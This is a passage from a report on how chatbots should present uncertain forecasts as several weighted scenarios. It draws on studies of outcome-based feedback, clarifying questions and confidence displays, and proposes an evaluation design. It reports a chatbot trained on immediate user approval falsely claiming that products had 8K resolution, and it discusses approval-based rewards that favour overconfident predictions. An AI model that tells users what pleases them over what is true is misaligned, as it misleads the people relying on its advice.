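Developers can still use feedback from users, who know things that a forecast score cannot measure, such as whether they understood the reply. But developers could improve that feedback by asking for it after users have seen what their choices led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings of this kind in *RLHS*. A language model played the customers and raters, and the outcomes were simulated, so the training did not have to wait for real results.

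The researchers then tested the chatbots with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about three products before deciding whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot straight away. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The results were:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
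|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots at first. After learning the outcome, they became much less satisfied with the one trained on immediate ratings. In one example, that chatbot said two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did. Honesty therefore lowered immediate approval very little, which is encouraging for replies that admit doubt.

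This is the only training method in this section that researchers tested for its effect on users' satisfaction, and it did not involve replies with several scenarios. The products' features were also settled facts, so a truthful chatbot could always be right, whereas the start-up's future is uncertain. If the company survived, which would happen 60% of the time, a user might be happiest with the chatbot that had flatly predicted survival. Ratings based only on which reply came true would bring back the incentive to make a single confident prediction.

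A developer could reduce this problem by showing raters several simulated futures for the same decision, including some in which the company closes, and asking them how well each reply prepared the applicant for all of them. This version is still a proposal, and the simulations would need realistic probabilities.

Developers could also ask raters a more specific question, such as "Which reply would help you prepare if your first guess turned out to be wrong?" None of the training experiments here tested such questions. They call for some caution because students in the demand experiment rated scenarios highly useful even though their forecasts were worse. A question about usefulness may work better if raters must first make a decision and explain what information it depends on.

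Finally, user approval could be one of several reward signals. Forecasting researchers already combine rewards, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes evidence that adding a Brier score to a reward for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration. Adding approval is riskier because, unlike the formatting penalty in *AlphaBet*, it can differ between valid forecasts. The honest start-up forecast beats the certain one by 0.245 in expected Brier score. If approval added 0.30 to the certain forecast's reward, the worse forecast would earn the higher combined reward. A safer design might use approval only to choose between replies with the same scenarios and probabilities, so that users could influence the wording and length without changing the forecast.

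## How to present several scenarios to a user

A well-trained model can make an honest forecast but present it unhelpfully. A chatbot's designer has to decide whether a reply should name alternatives, whether the chatbot should ask a question first, and how to arrange and word the outcomes. There is direct experimental evidence on only some of these choices.

### When one answer is enough

If the start-up had already signed a binding sale agreement, the chatbot could present an acquisition as the only scenario. Extra options are a drawback in clear cases, as they were when people labelled easy photographs.

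One answer is also enough if the alternatives would not change what the user does. But there is usually more to decide than yes or no. Suppose the applicant could take the job and set money aside, which costs 1 point whatever happens and saves 10 points if the company closes:

| Choice | Independent (60%) | Acquired (25%) | Closed (15%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 10 | 4 | −20 | 4.0 |
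| Take it and set money aside | 9 | 3 | −11 | 4.5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The applicant should take the job with or without the savings, so a designer might think that the risk of closure makes no difference. It does, because it makes the savings worthwhile. A precaution pays for itself when:

chance of the outcome > cost of the precaution / loss that it prevents

Here the threshold is 1/10, so the reply should mention closure if its probability is 15% but could leave it out at 5%. The same rule would keep a 5% chance of an aneurysm on a doctor's list, since a scan is a small burden compared with a missed aneurysm. The experiments described so far have not shown that people decide better when a chatbot follows this rule. A chatbot also rarely has information about what a loss would mean to a particular user.

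### When to ask first

Asking the user a question helps when the request is ambiguous. The applicant can easily say whether "the company" means the employer or the product. Asking whether the founders will sell would gain nothing, because the applicant doesn't know, and it might lead the chatbot to repeat the applicant's own guess.

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured the effects of asking users too few or too many questions. Their simulated users revealed a preference only when a model asked about it or got it wrong. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4 normally answered at once and made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling it to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity cut that to 0.28, but it repeated itself 1.83 times per conversation, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

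The researchers also wrote a prompt based on examples of both kinds of failure. With it, 39% of conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions, compared with 32% by default and 25% when the model always asked. They developed the prompt on conversations from the same collections of questions, so it may help less on other questions. Their definition of a necessary question is still useful. A question is necessary if it concerns something the user cares about, and for everything else any reasonable assumption will do.

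Real users may check an answer less carefully after the assistant asks them a question. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each decision came with three firm requirements, such as installation within a week, and left three preferences open. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the others got a reply immediately. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement. One, for example, suggested a lock that the participant could install without help, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

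| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but trust ratings did not differ significantly. Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the replies now matched what people had asked for. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of replies to 11%. But the questions barely affected how well people told good replies from faulty ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and faulty replies was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

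People were less critical of topics they had discussed with the assistant. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with a fault in a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. The exchange may have made the topic feel settled, or people may have skimmed a paragraph that matched what they had said they wanted. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems apply stricter checks to the parts they asked about and show which requirements they have checked.

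In the start-up example, a chatbot might reasonably ask how long the applicant's savings would last. The answer should change the advice but not the 15% chance of closure. If the experiment's result holds for forecasts, which nobody has tested, the applicant will scrutinise the savings advice least.

### How many outcomes, and which comes first

Readers seemed to learn more from two conflicting passages but not from three, and five AI advisers did not help significantly more than one. Neither result establishes how many outcomes a forecast can usefully include. A sensible but untested starting point is to separate outcomes that call for different preparation and combine the rest. A buyout and a merger raise much the same questions about contracts and shares, so they can be listed together. The outcomes should cover every possibility, or the reply should assign some probability to "something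 else".

Indirect evidence supports starting with the best guess. Eye doctors who used a medical chatbot wanted more focus on the most likely diagnosis, and human advisers kept their influence when they gave a range around a central estimate. But readers may stop reading there, much as people judging used-car prices relied on an AI system's combined advice. Putting the alternatives in the next sentence might reduce this risk, though that is a guess.

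The order of the alternatives may matter less, since it made little difference when students wrote best-case and worst-case accounts of an assignment.

### Numbers, words and expandable detail

Users often want confidence expressed as a number, but they don't necessarily trust an answer more when it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence". The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Initial trust was lowest for answers with a percentage (85% or 30%), significantly below answers with a high or low label, but only by about 0.13 standard deviations. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference, while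 trust was about 1.9 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

This is weak evidence against giving probabilities for scenarios. The percentages described the chatbot's confidence in one answer, which interviewees understood in different ways. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. "A 15% chance that the company will have closed" is easier to interpret because it names the event.

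Overstating a forecast can reduce trust later. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points on a five-point scale after users learned the correct answer when the chatbot had shown high confidence, and by 0.41 when it had shown low confidence. This is a reason not to present a 60% chance as a definite prediction.

The chatbot can express doubt without undermining confidence in its competence by saying that the event is uncertain and what information would reduce the uncertainty. "The company's accounts would make these figures more precise" is more useful than "I'm not sure", which lowered people's ratings of human advisers. But "I'm not sure" also made people more careful with wrong medical answers, and the more informative wording may lack that benefit. This has not been tested.

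An interface can hide some of the reasoning until the user clicks to see it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees tended to prefer details that opened within the chat over pop-up panels, and liked to see the relevant extract from a source. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed *U-Lens*, an interface for long answers with many doubtful claims. They first watched 12 people mark passages that seemed uncertain. The doubts concerned individual words, whole paragraphs and contradictions between sentences, which a single confidence score cannot convey. U-Lens groups the doubtful content into items to inspect, ranks them, and offers an explanation and possible next steps for each.

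Eighteen people tried both U-Lens and a version that only showed confidence cues. With U-Lens they checked answers more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The test was small and involved checking generated text, whereas the applicant can't check whether the start-up will close. Ranking could still help the applicant, who has limited time, decide which fact to look up first.

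Designers should keep essential information visible without a click. In the clarifying-question experiment, people opened at least one source for only 46% of replies without questions and 37% of replies with them. It therefore seems safer to show the outcomes and their probabilities upfront and put the supporting evidence behind a click.

### Keeping the unwelcome outcome in view

An applicant who wants the job may read all three scenarios and plan only for survival, much as students disregarded their own worst-case accounts. It might help to give each outcome a probability and a similarly plain description, or to ask a question that makes the applicant take the unwelcome outcome into account. Zheng and colleagues propose following an answer with a prompt to compare it with the user's requirements. They cite earlier research in which interventions that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance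 but received worse ratings.

In the start-up example, the chatbot could ask how long the applicant could manage if the company closed. The applicant would have to give closure some thought to answer, but could easily skim a warning. This use of a question is untested, and a developer who tuned replies on immediate ratings might remove it before finding out whether it worked.

### The start-up reply, rewritten

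With these choices, the reply might read:

> My best guess, at 60%, is that the company will still be independent and funded in two years. I put the chance that another firm will have bought it or merged with it at 25%, and the chance that it will have closed at 15%. The company's accounts would make these estimates more precise, so before deciding I would ask how many months its cash will last and whether investors have agreed to provide more. If the founders are talking to a buyer, a sale becomes more likely. If the company has less than six months of cash and no new money coming, closure becomes the most likely outcome and I would turn the job down. Otherwise, I would take the job if the salary alone makes it worthwhile, set some money aside, and get the terms for your shares in a sale in writing. You lose little by doing this if the company does well, and you are better protected if it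 closes. How many months could you manage if your pay stopped?

The original gave the three outcomes equal weight in one sentence. The new version starts with the most likely one and immediately gives the others. It adds mergers to the second outcome because a merger of equals didn't fit any of the original three. It includes no question about what "the company" means, since someone with a job offer almost certainly means the employer.

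The second paragraph adds a sign that distinguishes the outcomes. A good sign is much more common before one outcome than before the others. Suppose that 10% of start-ups that stay independent were this short of cash two years earlier, along with 20% of those that another firm acquires and 60% of those that close. Multiplying each figure by the original chance of that outcome gives:

- independent: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06
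- acquired: 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05
- closed: 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

These add up to 0.20, so the new chances are 30%, 25% and 45%. The average value of taking the job falls from 4 to −5, or to −1.5 with money set aside, and declining becomes the best choice. The percentages are invented, and a real chatbot would need evidence for them before giving such firm advice.

The last paragraph offers a plan that makes sense across the outcomes. It values the job on salary alone because the shares may be worth nothing after a closure and an unknown amount after a sale. The final question is meant to remind the user that the company could close. These additions make the reply about five times as long as the original, and some users will not want to read it. The chatbot could show the first paragraph and the plan, and let the user open the rest.

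### What developers publish about uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of errors and recommends clarifying questions "as appropriate". The rules on both subjects were guidelines in the February 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. A guideline is a default that context alone can override, so a user who seemed impatient with caveats might stop getting them. By contrast, only an explicit instruction can override the rule on truthfulness, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

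OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should handle unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to be very helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". The honesty it describes includes being calibrated, as thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. It asks for honesty because people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AI systems tell them about the world.

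The hedged reply about the start-up would satisfy a rule that chatbots express uncertainty, and a 60% chance with no further detail could satisfy a rule that they be well calibrated. Neither rule alone requires a chatbot to name acquisition or closure as possible outcomes, so a developer who wants it to name them needs a more specific rule.

User feedback can also conflict with such rules. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback. A well-made set of scenarios fits that aim because it replaces both vague caveats and overconfident claims. But it is difficult to decide which caveats are unnecessary, since a hopeful applicant might consider a warning about possible closure to be one of them.

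### An evaluation that a team could run

A team could test the rewritten reply against a single answer based on the same forecast, randomly assigning which one participants read. Participants would give estimates before and after reading, and ratings before and after learning the outcome. The team could use past cases with the names removed, chosen without looking at how they turned out. Each participant would work through about ten cases, choosing one of the three options in the payoff table above for each.

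In some cases, the team should base the reply on a bad forecast, for example by swapping the probabilities of survival and closure. Participants should know that some advice will be unreliable. Without these cases, a format that only made people follow advice more often would look like an improvement.

The team could measure reliance on right and wrong advice by counting how many people switch to the reply's best guess after first favouring a different scenario. A sound 60% forecast will have the wrong favourite 40% of the time, so the team should also compare reliance on sound and corrupted forecasts. They can calculate Brier scores for participants' final probabilities to see whether the reply improved their forecasts.

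The payoff table measures decision quality. Someone who takes a flat prediction of survival literally will accept the job without savings, because that is worth 10 points instead of 9. A person who also considers the other outcomes will set money aside, which averages 4.5 points instead of 4. For the sound forecasts, the team can score each choice by its average value, so that luck in a single case does not decide the result. They should vary the payoffs between cases so that caution is sometimes a mistake.

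To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in good choices from 50% to 55%, a study needs about 1,600 independent choices in each group. But choices by the same person are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1 and each person makes ten choices, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or about 3,040 choices from just over 300 people in each group.

The team should average the second set of ratings over all the cases, including those where the company survived. It should decide in advance what to do if the measures conflict. If people initially prefer the flat prediction but choose better with scenarios, the team should not use the first ratings as a training reward for open questions. In a smaller follow-up, the team could then give both kinds of reply to people with real job offers and ask them some months later what they had done to prepare.
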